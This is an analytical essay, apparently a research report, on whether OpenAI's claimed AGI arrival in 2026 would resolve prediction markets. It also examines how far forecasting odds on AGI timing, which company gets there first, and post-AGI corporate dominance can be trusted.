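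In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's remarks as a historical claim that people may later date the AGI era from Astra, whatever its test scores. The first smartphone similarly began an era without having every feature of today's phones. This interpretation fits "AGI era" well, but it fits "we're there" less well because Brockman said that when discussing whether Astra qualifies as AGI.

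### Huang's claim and the AGI Society's comparison

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, declaring after the launch that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 8 September). He was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He had also made a similar claim before Astra came out. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists a Verge article from the end of August headlined "Jensen Huang says Nvidia achieved AGI, again — not that it matters".

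Neither man defined AGI or specified a test for it. The AGI Society, which is linked to an academic conference and a journal on AGI, therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had already proposed. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (10 September 2026), found evidence that Astra had several proposed components of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had tested it directly on others. The paper also found that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

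The widely differing proposals include the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. For both, the AGI Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Others involve making coffee, studying at a university and holding down a job. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Marcus pointed to those tasks in response to Huang.

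Astra's scores were uneven as well. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These results are good reason to call Astra unusually broad, but they can't settle whether it is AGI, because the answer depends on which tests one chooses.

### Brockman's words against the rules

Polymarket has a market that resolves Yes if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces by the end of 2026 that OpenAI has created AGI, according to *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, Orrery's page tracking the market. The main source for resolving the market is official information from OpenAI or its representative, but a consensus of credible reporting also counts.

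Brockman is an official representative of OpenAI, and he was speaking at its launch briefing. A trader holding Yes shares could argue that Brockman answered "I do think we're there" when asked about Astra, and that several news outlets reported this as the arrival of AGI. The rules don't require a formal announcement.

A trader holding No shares could reply that "for me personally" marks an opinion, that Brockman told readers to make up their own minds, and that he didn't say yes when a reporter offered him the chance to make it official. "We" could also mean humanity or the AI industry instead of OpenAI. No seems the better reading, because companies don't usually announce something and leave the audience to decide whether it is true. But the rules are loose enough that a reasonable person could decide on Yes.

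Kalshi's market on whether any company will achieve AGI is less open to interpretation. Under the rules listed on Solflare, a company must officially and explicitly announce that it has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like", "near-AGI" and "toward AGI" don't count. "AGI era" isn't on the list of excluded phrases, but Brockman doesn't say in any of the quoted sentences that OpenAI has achieved AGI.

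Kalshi verifies the outcome using the company, US securities filings and 19 news organizations, including Axios and the Washington Post. Axios wrote that Brockman believes OpenAI "has reached AGI", which contains one of the four accepted verbs. This paraphrase is better evidence for Yes than the quotations are, but a personal belief would still have to count as an official announcement.

A separate Kalshi market covers only OpenAI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the market's rule as a single sentence, with no list of excluded phrases and with OpenAI as the only source.

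| Market | Required statement | Source | Do Brockman's words qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, OpenAI by the end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative announces that it has created AGI | OpenAI, and a consensus of credible reporting | Arguable, probably not |
| Kalshi, OpenAI by the end of 2029 | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | OpenAI | Probably not, unless a president's opinion is a company announcement |
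| Kalshi, any company by the end of 2030 | A company explicitly states that it has achieved AGI | The company, securities filings and 19 news organizations | Not as quoted |

Huang's remarks wouldn't count in the two OpenAI markets, because he doesn't represent OpenAI. "AGI has arrived" wouldn't count in Kalshi's any-company market either, because it doesn't identify a company that achieved it. If Huang said that Nvidia had achieved AGI, as the August headline suggests, his words would fit the rule better than Brockman's did, and the market could resolve Yes because of a company that the main first-to-AGI questions don't list by name. But a headline isn't a quotation, and The Verge isn't one of Kalshi's 19 news organizations.

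On Polymarket, someone has to propose an outcome, which stands unless another person challenges it. If the source is ambiguous and the dispute continues, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. In May, Orrery had rated the risk of a disputed outcome as low, with no obvious warning signs. But in June, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* graded the rules C because they allow more than one source without a way to break a tie. Brockman's remarks exposed that weakness, because OpenAI's launch text and many of the headlines supported different outcomes.

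### The odds on an announcement

Before the launch, traders thought OpenAI was unlikely to announce AGI in 2026, but they expected some company to do so within a few years.

| Market and date of price | Before 2027 | Before 2028 | Before 2029 | Before 2030 | Before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, OpenAI, April 2026 | 15% | 26% | not shown | 44% | not covered |
| Polymarket, OpenAI, 18 May 2026 | 14% | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
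| Polymarket, OpenAI, 3 June 2026 | 12% | not covered | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Kalshi, any company, June 2026 | not shown | not shown | 64% | 71% | 73% |

The Polymarket figures come from a small market. Struct, a site that tracks trading data, counted 504 traders and $78,000 of trades in the market's history up to June, and Orrery recorded only $10 of trading in one 24-hour period in May. The fall from 14% to 12% may therefore mean very little.

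Kalshi's two markets together imply that if some company announces AGI before 2030, the chance that OpenAI announces first is at most about 62% (44/71). This limit is rough because the prices are about two months apart and the any-company market has a stricter rule.

In June 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 64% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2029, while Metaculus forecasters gave only a 25% chance that a system would pass a four-part AGI test by March 2029. The platforms have different participants, and the Metaculus test includes assembling a model car, which a company could ignore when claiming AGI. Even so, a gap this large suggests that many traders expected a company to claim AGI before it could meet a demanding definition.

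Nothing is known about how these prices moved after the briefing, whether anyone proposed settling a market based on Brockman's words, or how such a dispute ended. The same is true of first-to-AGI questions, since the last dated percentages are from June. However, Metaculus' question on the date of AGI still had a median of April 2030 in early December, so its forecasters evidently did not think Astra had passed the test.

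Even a known price from September would be difficult to interpret. Suppose a trader saw a 30% chance that the voters would accept Brockman's words as an announcement, and otherwise a 10% chance that OpenAI would say something clearer before the end of the year. A Yes share would then be worth:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37

At 37%, the price would be three times its June level, even though the calculation doesn't include Astra's abilities. Most of the price would reflect a forecast of how other people will interpret a sentence.

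Another weakness of announcement questions is that the company being forecast can choose the outcome. At 12 cents a share, anyone who knew that Brockman would make an explicit declaration could have multiplied their money by eight. Kalshi bars people with important non-public information, and employees of the news organizations it uses as sources, from trading in its any-company market. The Information reported in late 2025 that companies were scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

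### Who was first to solve Navier–Stokes?

A dispute in mathematics that same month shows how hard it can be to agree on who was first, even when everyone can check the result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite. On 8 September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

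The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI says his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which relied heavily on AI and needs no outside force. Terence Tao described it that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. OpenAI was therefore the first to publish a blow-up, and Buckmaster and Alpöge were the first to do so without an outside force. Who first had the decisive idea is still disputed, and checking the proofs line by line can't settle it because the dispute is about who knew what, and when.

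Most first-to-AGI questions avoid this argument by resolving to the organization that publishes first, even if a rival thought of the method earlier. If Anthropic said that OpenAI's AGI relied on Anthropic's unpublished ideas, the creator of Manifold's human-level AGI market would probably have to ignore the complaint or invent a rule.

The proof doesn't establish that Astra is AGI. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal OpenAI model generated it, while Astra helped put it into a form that a computer could check. If the internal model later turned out to be AGI, questions that count the first public evidence could resolve in OpenAI's favor well before questions that require a product customers can use.

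### What a company gains by claiming AGI

Until 2026, declaring AGI could have changed OpenAI's business. Its original agreement with Microsoft, its largest investor, covered rights only to technology from before AGI and let OpenAI's board decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object.

The two companies changed this in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI was to keep sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified one. In April 2026 they renegotiated again and removed the payment terms that depended on AGI, which left no contractual reason to put Brockman's claim before a panel. Brockman didn't disagree when Stratechery's interviewer remarked that AGI was out of the Microsoft agreement, and he made the same point himself at the September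 briefing.

Removing the clause made it cheaper to claim AGI, and a cheap claim is weaker evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company has AGI, and that a company with AGI would say so 90% of the time. If a company without AGI would make the claim only 10% of the time, because experts would check it and money would depend on the answer, hearing the claim should raise the observer's estimate to:

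(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%

If a company without AGI would make the claim 60% of the time, the same calculation gives only 27%. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why Brockman's statement would have been much bigger news in 2025.

OpenAI still had commercial reasons to make the claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* notes that the Financial Times presented Astra as arriving ahead of a planned stock market listing, while cheaper Chinese models were affecting arguments about what OpenAI and Anthropic are worth. Investors may pay more for the company that built AGI than for one of several with a good model. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term, and that this had no downside for OpenAI.

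But Siegler says such proclamations could feed the public backlash against AI. They also invite scrutiny, and TechRepublic quickly noticed the missing result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. An explicit claim would carry more risk than a personal opinion, especially for a company about to sell shares to the public, since investors who felt misled could sue.

Brockman's wording got OpenAI headlines with less risk than a formal declaration, but that caution may have kept OpenAI from counting as the first company to announce AGI. If Anthropic or Google had plainly stated the following week that it had achieved AGI, a forecasting question about which company would announce it first might well have resolved in the rival's favor.

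## How far can the percentages be trusted?

The odds on who builds AGI first come from small crowds. At last count, Metaculus had 98 forecasters on this question, compared with about 1,900 on its question about the date of AGI, and Manifold's human-level AGI market had 60 traders.

Metaculus gives the newest forecasts most of the weight, so the 98 forecasts are also less precise than 98 equally weighted ones would be. The number of equally weighted forecasts that would be just as precise is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. That is about 34 for the 98 forecasts and about 170 for the 1,900 on the date question. The date question therefore has about twenty times as many forecasts, but its crowd is effectively only five times as large.

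By the same calculation, the 78 forecasters behind the June 2026 odds count as about 30. Suppose their individual figures for Anthropic have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which is a guess. The margin of error for the median is then about:

1.96 × 1.25 × 15 ÷ √30 = 6.7 points

The 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error, and the 1.25 accounts for medians varying more from sample to sample than averages do. Alphabet led Anthropic by 6.7 points, so another 78 people with the same spread of opinions might have put Anthropic first.

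More forecasters would reduce this random error, but not the errors that forecasters share. Participants are self-selected, and those outside the labs can rely only on public benchmarks, launches and news. Few people outside OpenAI, for example, could have accounted for the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof.

The list of options may also bias forecasters in the same direction. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, describe a bias called partition dependence, in which people start by giving each option on a list an equal chance, then adjust too little. Suppose forecasters believe that organizations outside the top three have a 20% chance, but their answers move a fifth of the way towards an equal split. Three of Metaculus' six options are outsiders, so the outsiders would get 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 50%, or 26%. On Manifold,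 where five of the eight options are outsiders, they would get 28.5%. The longer list would then account for 2.5 points of the ten-point gap between the platforms in November 2025.

### Do people inside the laboratories bet?

Some traders do use inside information, at least on other questions. OpenAI fired an employee who had used its confidential information in connection with prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* also describes a wider search that flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspicious. *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential information to make more than $1.2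 million on Polymarket bets about search trends.

The companies' policies restrict the use of confidential information, so an employee who bet using only public information would not clearly break them. OpenAI forbids employees to use confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Google called the engineer's alleged bets a serious breach of its policies, according to heise online's *Insider Trading*.

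The real-money platforms tightened their own rules in 2026. In March, Polymarket barred bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by anyone who can influence the outcome, according to Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026). In June, Kalshi began requiring traders in sensitive markets to name their employer, and it can disqualify them based on where they work. Quartz (2026) reported that Kalshi did not plan to check the answers unless circumstances required an inquiry.

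These measures matter less for Metaculus and Manifold, which host the first-to-AGI questions, because participants there have little to gain personally. Lab employees may well be among the 98 forecasters or the 60 traders, but the participant counts don't show where anyone works.

Excluding insiders makes a market fairer but removes information from its price. The loss is greatest for questions about one company's plans, such as the date of its next model. It is smaller for the question of who will build AGI first, because an OpenAI engineer knows what OpenAI has built but has to guess at unreleased work at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Short-term questions also attract far more money. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million, whereas Manifold's human-level AGI market had very little even in play money.

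### The cost of waiting

Long shots can stay overpriced because betting against them ties up money for years, and the more that money could earn elsewhere, the more overpriced they can stay. Suppose an organization has a 1% chance of building AGI first, its "Yes" shares trade at 0.10, and the market settles in three years. A "No" share costs 0.90 and is worth 0.99 on average, a gain of 10%. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere would gain 12.5% over the same three years, and so does better by not betting.

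Betting against the organization pays only if its price is above:

1 − 0.99 ÷ 1.04³ = 12%

Prices of 5% or 10% can persist even if every trader agrees that they are too high. The longer traders must wait for the market to resolve, and the more they could earn by investing elsewhere, the higher such a price can be.

| Yearly return elsewhere | Settles in one year | Settles in three years | Settles in five years |
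|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 12% | 19% |
| 10% | 10% | 26% | 39% |

In November 2025, Manifold's human-level AGI market had about four years left to run. At a 4% return, the threshold was about 15%. The five options outside the top three were all below it, and together they made up more than a third of the total odds.

The leaders' prices are also less exact than they look. If a share priced at 30% settles in three years, buying pays only for traders who put the chance above 34%, and selling pays only for those who put it below 21%. Traders whose estimates fall between 21% and 34% stay out. Most of that range lies below the price, so the delay discourages sellers more than buyers and tends to push low prices up.

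Traders can sell before the market resolves if the price moves their way. Someone who buys "No" at 0.90 and sells at 0.95 six months later makes almost 6%. But this depends on other traders correcting the price in the meantime, and those traders face the same costs.

### Evidence on long-term prices

Page and Clemen tested the theory on 1,787 markets from Intrade, a real-money site, with more than 500,000 trades, by comparing contract prices with how often the events happened. Events priced at 20% happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80% happened 87.4%, so prices were too close to 50% at both ends. The bias was stronger more than 100 days before a market closed. It was also stronger in political markets, where events priced at 20% happened only 10.9% of the time.

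The longest of those markets lasted only 649 days, less than half the time Manifold's market had left in November 2025. But Page and Clemen found no sign that low trading volume made the bias worse. Manifold's small pool of mana makes its prices volatile, but it may not push them in any particular direction.

Their results also suggest a rough correction for Manifold's odds. Page and Clemen fitted a curve to their data, in which p is the price and f is how often such events happened:

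(1 − f) ÷ f = (0.94 × (1 − p) ÷ p)^1.25

The table applies this curve to Manifold's eight prices and rescales the results to total 100%.

| | Manifold, November 2025 | Manifold, corrected | Metaculus, same week |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.8% (with Microsoft) | 34.0% (with Microsoft) | 21.5% |
| Google | 23.8% | 26.5% | 35.2% |
| Anthropic | 11.9% | 10.7% | 17.7% |
| Everyone else | 35.5% | 28.9% | 25.6% |

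The correction removes two-thirds of the gap between the platforms' odds on outsiders but widens the gap on OpenAI. Overpriced long shots could explain why Manifold's odds were more spread out than Metaculus', but not why the two platforms had different favourites. The curve covers overpricing from any cause, including partition dependence, so adding the two effects together would count partition dependence twice. The curve also fits a market with eight options only roughly, since the corrected figures totalled just 76% before rescaling.

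Other evidence is more favorable to long-term markets. *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run* (Berg, Nelson and Rietz, 2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with polls for five US presidential elections. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time, and it also beat the polls more than 100 days before the vote. But polls measure current opinion and don't try to predict how it will change, so the market could have been more accurate than polls and still had biased prices.

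Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, suggests that the cost of waiting causes less bias than Page and Clemen found. Maresca used AI language models as traders and gave them the same information whether a market lasted four days or two years. Maresca knew the true probabilities, and the longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with 4.7 to 10.9 points in Page and Clemen's data. The difference may arise because real traders know less about distant events, which would make their prices less accurate even if waiting cost nothing. But language models may also trade more rationally than people do, and human fans of a company may overpay to bet on it.

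### Interest, loans and play money

Platforms can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on open bets. Kalshi has done so since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. If the interest matched the 4% available elsewhere, the 12% threshold in the example would fall to about 1%. In Maresca's simulation, interest recovered about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait and raised the share of wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

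Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but its long-term prices were still biased. Even with interest, traders lose out by holding a long-term bet if they could earn more in the stock market or from a series of quick bets. When Maresca wrote, too few real long-term markets had settled to test the newer interest policies. Those policies apply to the announcement markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, so they don't improve the first-to-AGI odds on Manifold.

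Mana can't go into a savings account, so the alternative to a long-term bet on Manifold is another bet there. For a skilled trader, those other bets can return more than bank interest. Page and Clemen point out that someone who makes just 2% per trade gains more than 10% in five trades. A trader who can make 10% a year that way has no reason to bet against an answer with no chance of winning that is priced at 25% if the market settles in three years. The best traders are then the most likely to stay away, leaving the price to be set by people who enjoy the question or support one of the companies.

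Loans would help. If a trader could borrow back half of a stake without interest and use it elsewhere at a 4% return until the market settled, the threshold in the example would fall from 12% to about 7%.

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so someone who thinks a newcomer has a 1% chance can enter 1%, however long the question runs. This matters a great deal for a question that closes at the end of 2075. In a real-money market that paid out only then, the price of an outcome with a 1% chance could stay as high as 85%, because traders who could earn 4% a year elsewhere would earn less by betting against it.

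The delay weakens Metaculus forecasters' incentives in a different way. Metaculus scores them only when the question resolves, which could be in 2030 or decades later, and many of them may have left the site by then. In the meantime, they face no penalty for answering carelessly or failing to update.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

A market could pay people without waiting for the outcome by basing payments on later forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, show how this could work. Participants give their probabilities one at a time and can see all the earlier ones. After every forecast, the market has a small chance of ending. The final forecast then takes the place of the outcome, and earlier participants earn money if they moved the probability towards it.

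The reward for changing the probability from "old" to "new", when the final forecast is F, is:

F × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − F) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

Suppose the probability that Anthropic will be first is 20% when a new forecaster arrives, and the market ends at 35%. The table shows the forecaster's reward, multiplied by 100, for different answers.

| New forecaster's answer | Reward |
|---|---|
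| 10% | −16.6 |
| 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 5.5 |
| 35% | 6.1 |
| 50% | 1.5 |

The new forecaster does best by matching the final forecast, which they can't know in advance. But the last participant will have seen everything the earlier ones revealed. If the others are honest and well informed, a forecaster who believes the chance is 35% should expect the final forecast to be about 35% too, so answering honestly is the best strategy.

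Someone near the end of the market could cheat by misleading the last participant. To prevent this, the last few participants receive a flat fee, and nobody knows when the market will end. Enough people then forecast after anyone paid by results for their information to outweigh a false answer. If the organizers want 50 people paid by results and ten paid the flat fee, they give the market a 1 in 60 chance of ending after each forecast. It would last for about 60 forecasts on average, even if AGI took another forty years.

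Participants could also agree to repeat the existing number, but they would all earn zero because the reward is for improving on the previous forecast. They would expect to earn more by forecasting honestly.

This design would remove the need to wait for AGI or decide whether it had arrived. Its weakness is that it assumes each participant's information is independent of everyone else's, given the true answer. AI forecasters read many of the same leaderboards and commentators. If those sources all overrate OpenAI, the final forecaster will probably overrate it too, and the market will reward people for sharing the mistake. The design also assumes that participants are fully rational and start from the same beliefs. Srinivasan and colleagues note that tests of related methods have been limited, with mixed results.

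The design also doesn't remove the problem of definitions. Participants who disagreed about what counts as AGI would be predicting one another's definitions as well as which organization builds it first. None of the first-to-AGI questions on Metaculus or Manifold uses this design.

### Does play money matter?

Using real money does not seem to make prediction markets more accurate in sport. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers, Pennock and colleagues, 2004) compared prices on a real-money site, TradeSports, and a play-money site, NewsFutures, at noon on the day of each of 208 American football games.

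| | TradeSports (real money) | NewsFutures (play money) |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1% | 65.6% |
| Games won by the favourite | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average error (lower is better) | 0.439 | 0.436 |

The difference in error was far too small to be statistically significant. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects of real money cancelled out. It gives people a stronger reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to those who happen to be rich. With play money, traders can become rich only by predicting well, and some NewsFutures traders had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

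Football games are very different from the race to AGI, since traders on both sites had plentiful statistics and learned the result within hours. *Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate for events outside sport. Play money is therefore a reason to doubt Manifold's odds somewhat more, though probably a smaller one than the long wait for a result.

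The football data also suggest that combining two sources improves accuracy. Trading on either site whenever the other disagreed would have made a profit, at least on paper, so the best estimate lay between the two sites' odds. A simple average of the Metaculus and Manifold odds for November 2025 gives Alphabet 29.5%, OpenAI 25% and Anthropic 15%. Manifold's figure for OpenAI includes Microsoft, so the 25% is slightly too high.

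### The platforms' own records

Manifold advertised in 2025 that its forecasts were, on average, within four percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size matters little for an option at 50%, but it would be a third of Anthropic's 12%. The average also covers every kind of question, including elections and sport, and most markets take less than four years to resolve.

Metaculus has published results for AI questions. They use the Brier score, which for a yes/no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the community prediction's average score at different times before the outcome, with the number of questions in brackets. The figures date from about 2023.

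| Time before the outcome | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.112 (1,463) | 0.205 (40) |
| Six months | 0.127 (777) | 0.240 (21) |
| One year | 0.145 (334) | 0.254 (13) |
| Three years | 0.133 (57) | 0.292 (1) |
| Five years | 0.278 (8) | none |

A year ahead, Metaculus's community prediction on AI questions did slightly worse than answering 50% every time, and critics described its AI forecasts as close to chance. Metaculus replied that its own analysis found an average Brier score of 0.207 on AI questions, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25, and that forecasters had done better on questions with numerical answers. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who only answered 71% or 29% would score about 0.207, so that score implies some useful knowledge, but not much.

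Thirteen questions are too few to establish that the crowd was worse than chance, and the AI questions may have been harder than the rest. Still, Metaculus got a much better score of 0.107 on the same 13 questions when it used a formula that gave more weight to forecasters with good records. This suggests that some participants knew a good deal that wasn't reflected in the ordinary median, which is where the first-to-AGI percentages come from.

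The median forecast is hard for individuals to beat. Metaculus has reported that its community prediction regularly ranks in the top ten on the site's leaderboard, so a reader who disagrees with the odds needs a better reason than general doubt about crowds. But a leaderboard only compares forecasters with one another, and they could all be wrong if the question is hard enough.

### Similar questions that have already settled

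The closest match is Manifold's market on who would lead the AGI race at the end of 2025, where OpenAI was the favourite at 32% that April. The surviving copy predates the outcome, so it doesn't show which company the market's author chose. Google, at 17% in April, led the public rankings late that year, but the author was relying on personal judgement and could have chosen another company.

If Google had won after traders gave it a 17% chance, that would not have shown they were bad forecasters, because outcomes with a 17% chance should happen about one time in six. The traders would still have done better than someone with no information, who would have split the odds equally among the nine options and given Google only 11%.

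Only 23 people forecast on Good Judgment Open's question about the 2025 ARC Prize, compared with an average of 136 for the site's questions in their first six months. The final forecast gave OpenAI 29% and "Another organization", the correct answer, 28%. Its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for all seven options, was 0.65. That was better than the 0.86 an equal split among the options would have scored.

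The six named companies had a combined 73% chance in the final forecast, but none of them won. That forecast came just before the organizers announced the winners, so the result can't be used to judge long-term accuracy.

Favourites did better in two other contests. Anthropic was the favourite to top Arena in March 2026, at 54%, and it did. OpenAI was the favourite to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3 first, at 32%. It passed that mark in September, so it probably won that market unless a rival got there earlier.

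Counting the ARC Prize, a favourite at 29% lost and favourites at 32% and 54% won. If those odds were exactly right, the chance of this combination was 0.71 × 0.32 × 0.54, or 12%. If each favourite's true chance was ten points lower, it was 8%, and if each was ten points higher, it was 16%. Three results are too few to distinguish between these possibilities, and a ten-point error would be enough to change the order of the leading companies on Metaculus.

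A proper test would need many more cases. If favourites given a 33% chance actually won only 20% of the time, researchers would need more than ninety settled questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. The question of who builds AGI first can be settled only once, so nearly all the others would have to be about benchmarks, leaderboards and prizes. Even a good record on those would not show that the same forecasters can predict a race that lasts for years and has no agreed endpoint.

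## Does a high chance of being first mean a high chance of dominating?

Even perfectly accurate odds on who will build AGI first don't measure how much power the winner would get. In a lottery with a million tickets, for example, each ticket has a tiny chance of winning, but the winner still takes the whole jackpot. In June 2026, the race was about as open, by Metaculus' odds, as one among four equally strong organizations. Forecasters who gave those odds might expect the organizations to share power afterwards, or they might expect one to take nearly all of it and not know which.

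### Two chances multiplied together

The chance that the first organization to build AGI goes on to dominate is a sum with one term for each organization:

P(the first dominates) = sum of [P(organization is first) × P(it dominates if first)]

A race with an overwhelming favourite can be far less likely to end in domination than a wide-open one. If one company is 90% likely to be first, but any winner has only a 5% chance of dominating, the chance that some company dominates is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 5%, or 5%. If four companies are equally likely to be first and any winner has a 60% chance of dominating, that chance is 4 × 0.25 × 60%, or 60%.

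In both cases the odds on who is first don't affect the total chance that the winner dominates, because every winner has the same chance of dominating. They matter only if some organizations would be more likely than others to dominate if they were first. Suppose Alphabet would have a 10% chance of dominating if it were first, and any other organization would have a 3% chance. If Alphabet has a 33.1% chance of being first, the total is 5.3%. Doubling Alphabet's chance of being first would raise the total only to 7.6%.

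The two chances may still be linked in practice, because a company would usually become a 90% favourite by being far ahead, and a long lead would also help it dominate. Close odds are weaker evidence that power will be shared, since one company can pull away late in an even race. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a latecomer dominates, as Google did in search.

### Metaculus' odds on dominance

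In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance that a single AI company will dominate the world economy five years after AGI, and a 5% chance that an AI company will be a military power by then. Both figures had fallen since the previous year.

| Date | A single AI company dominates the world economy | An AI company is a military power |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 7% (54 forecasters) | 10% (55 forecasters) |
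| November 2025 | 6% (70) | 6% (59) |
| June 2026 | 5% (78) | 5% (65) |

The archived pages for Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world economy?* (2024) and will_aldred's military question (2024) omit the resolution criteria, so it is unclear how large a share of the economy, or what kind of armed force, would count. Judging by the titles, the military question is easier to satisfy, since several companies could be military powers at once without any of them dominating. The two events could happen together, so the chance of at least one is between 5% and 10%.

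Some forecasters think domination is much more likely than 5%. In October 2024 the median on Metaculus was 7%, but the mean was 14.1%, because a minority gave very high answers. That winter, a quarter of the forecasts on the military question were above 26%, according to Metaculus. The median fairly summarizes what a typical forecaster believes, but anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing domination might prefer the mean.

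The 5% gives a rough upper limit on each company's chance of dominating if it is first. If Alphabet accounted for the whole 5%, its chance would be 5/33.1, or 15%. The same calculation gives 19% for Anthropic and 23% for OpenAI. With the 2024 mean instead of the 2026 median, Alphabet's limit would be 43%. These limits are rough because different people answered the two questions and may have had different kinds of AGI in mind.

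The 5% may be so low partly because forecasters expect modest growth. In the second half of 2026, 35 Metaculus forecasters gave a median forecast of 7.4% for the world's average annual growth five years after AGI. Five years at that rate would make the world economy 43% larger. A company that captured all the extra output would have only 30% of the total (0.43 ÷ 1.43), unless it also took business from existing firms.

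Neither question covers domination by a government, so both could resolve No if a state took over a company's AGI and used it to dominate other countries. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters answering another question by will_aldred gave a 30% chance that nuclear deterrence would have stopped working five years after AGI. Many of them evidently think AGI could upset the military balance without making a company a military power.

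Both questions belong to Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that covers only futures in which AGI does not cause human extinction. This restriction makes little difference for the forecasters who gave extinction within five years a 1% chance, but a large one for the Metaculus employee who announced the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* and put the risk of catastrophe at around 60%. The employee also advises readers to look at the reasoning behind long-term forecasts like these before giving them much weight.

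Another problem is that Metaculus plans to resolve both questions on 1 January 2036, so five full years can pass only if AGI arrives by the start of 2031. But in June 2026 the median forecast date for AGI was December 2032. Some forecasters may have lowered their answers because they expected time to run out, while others may have assumed that Metaculus would extend the deadline.

### How soon after AGI would superintelligence come?

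The first company would have a better chance of dominating if its AGI soon led to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast among 357 Metaculus forecasters was that superintelligence would come 28.1 months after "weak" AGI. They gave a 25% chance that it would take less than 8.5 months and a 25% chance that it would take more than 117 months, almost ten years. In a July 2025 copy of Metaculus' *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), forecasters gave a 12% chance that it would take more than fifty years.

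The expected interval has become shorter. The median on this question, written by the user casens, fell from 42.2 months in November 2024 to 29.9 by July 2025. It rose to 32.6 that October, then fell to 28.1.

The 28 months start from "weak" AGI, which has to pass an easier test than the AGI in the usual Metaculus forecast. Forecasters expected weak AGI in September 2027, about three years before the more general system described in the four-part test. Adding 28 months gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before the median date for the general system. This contradiction arises partly because different people answered the questions, and partly because medians of separate forecasts can't simply be added together. A superintelligence could also fail the four-part test if it lacked a suitable robot for assembling a model car.

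A given lead matters more when the interval between weak AGI and superintelligence is shorter. A lognormal curve fitted to the median and the 25th percentile gives about a 10% chance that superintelligence follows weak AGI within three months, and about 22% within seven months. A company that reached weak AGI three months before any other would therefore have about a 10% chance of reaching superintelligence before its closest rival reached weak AGI. This assumes that the length of the lead is unrelated to how quickly superintelligence arrives.

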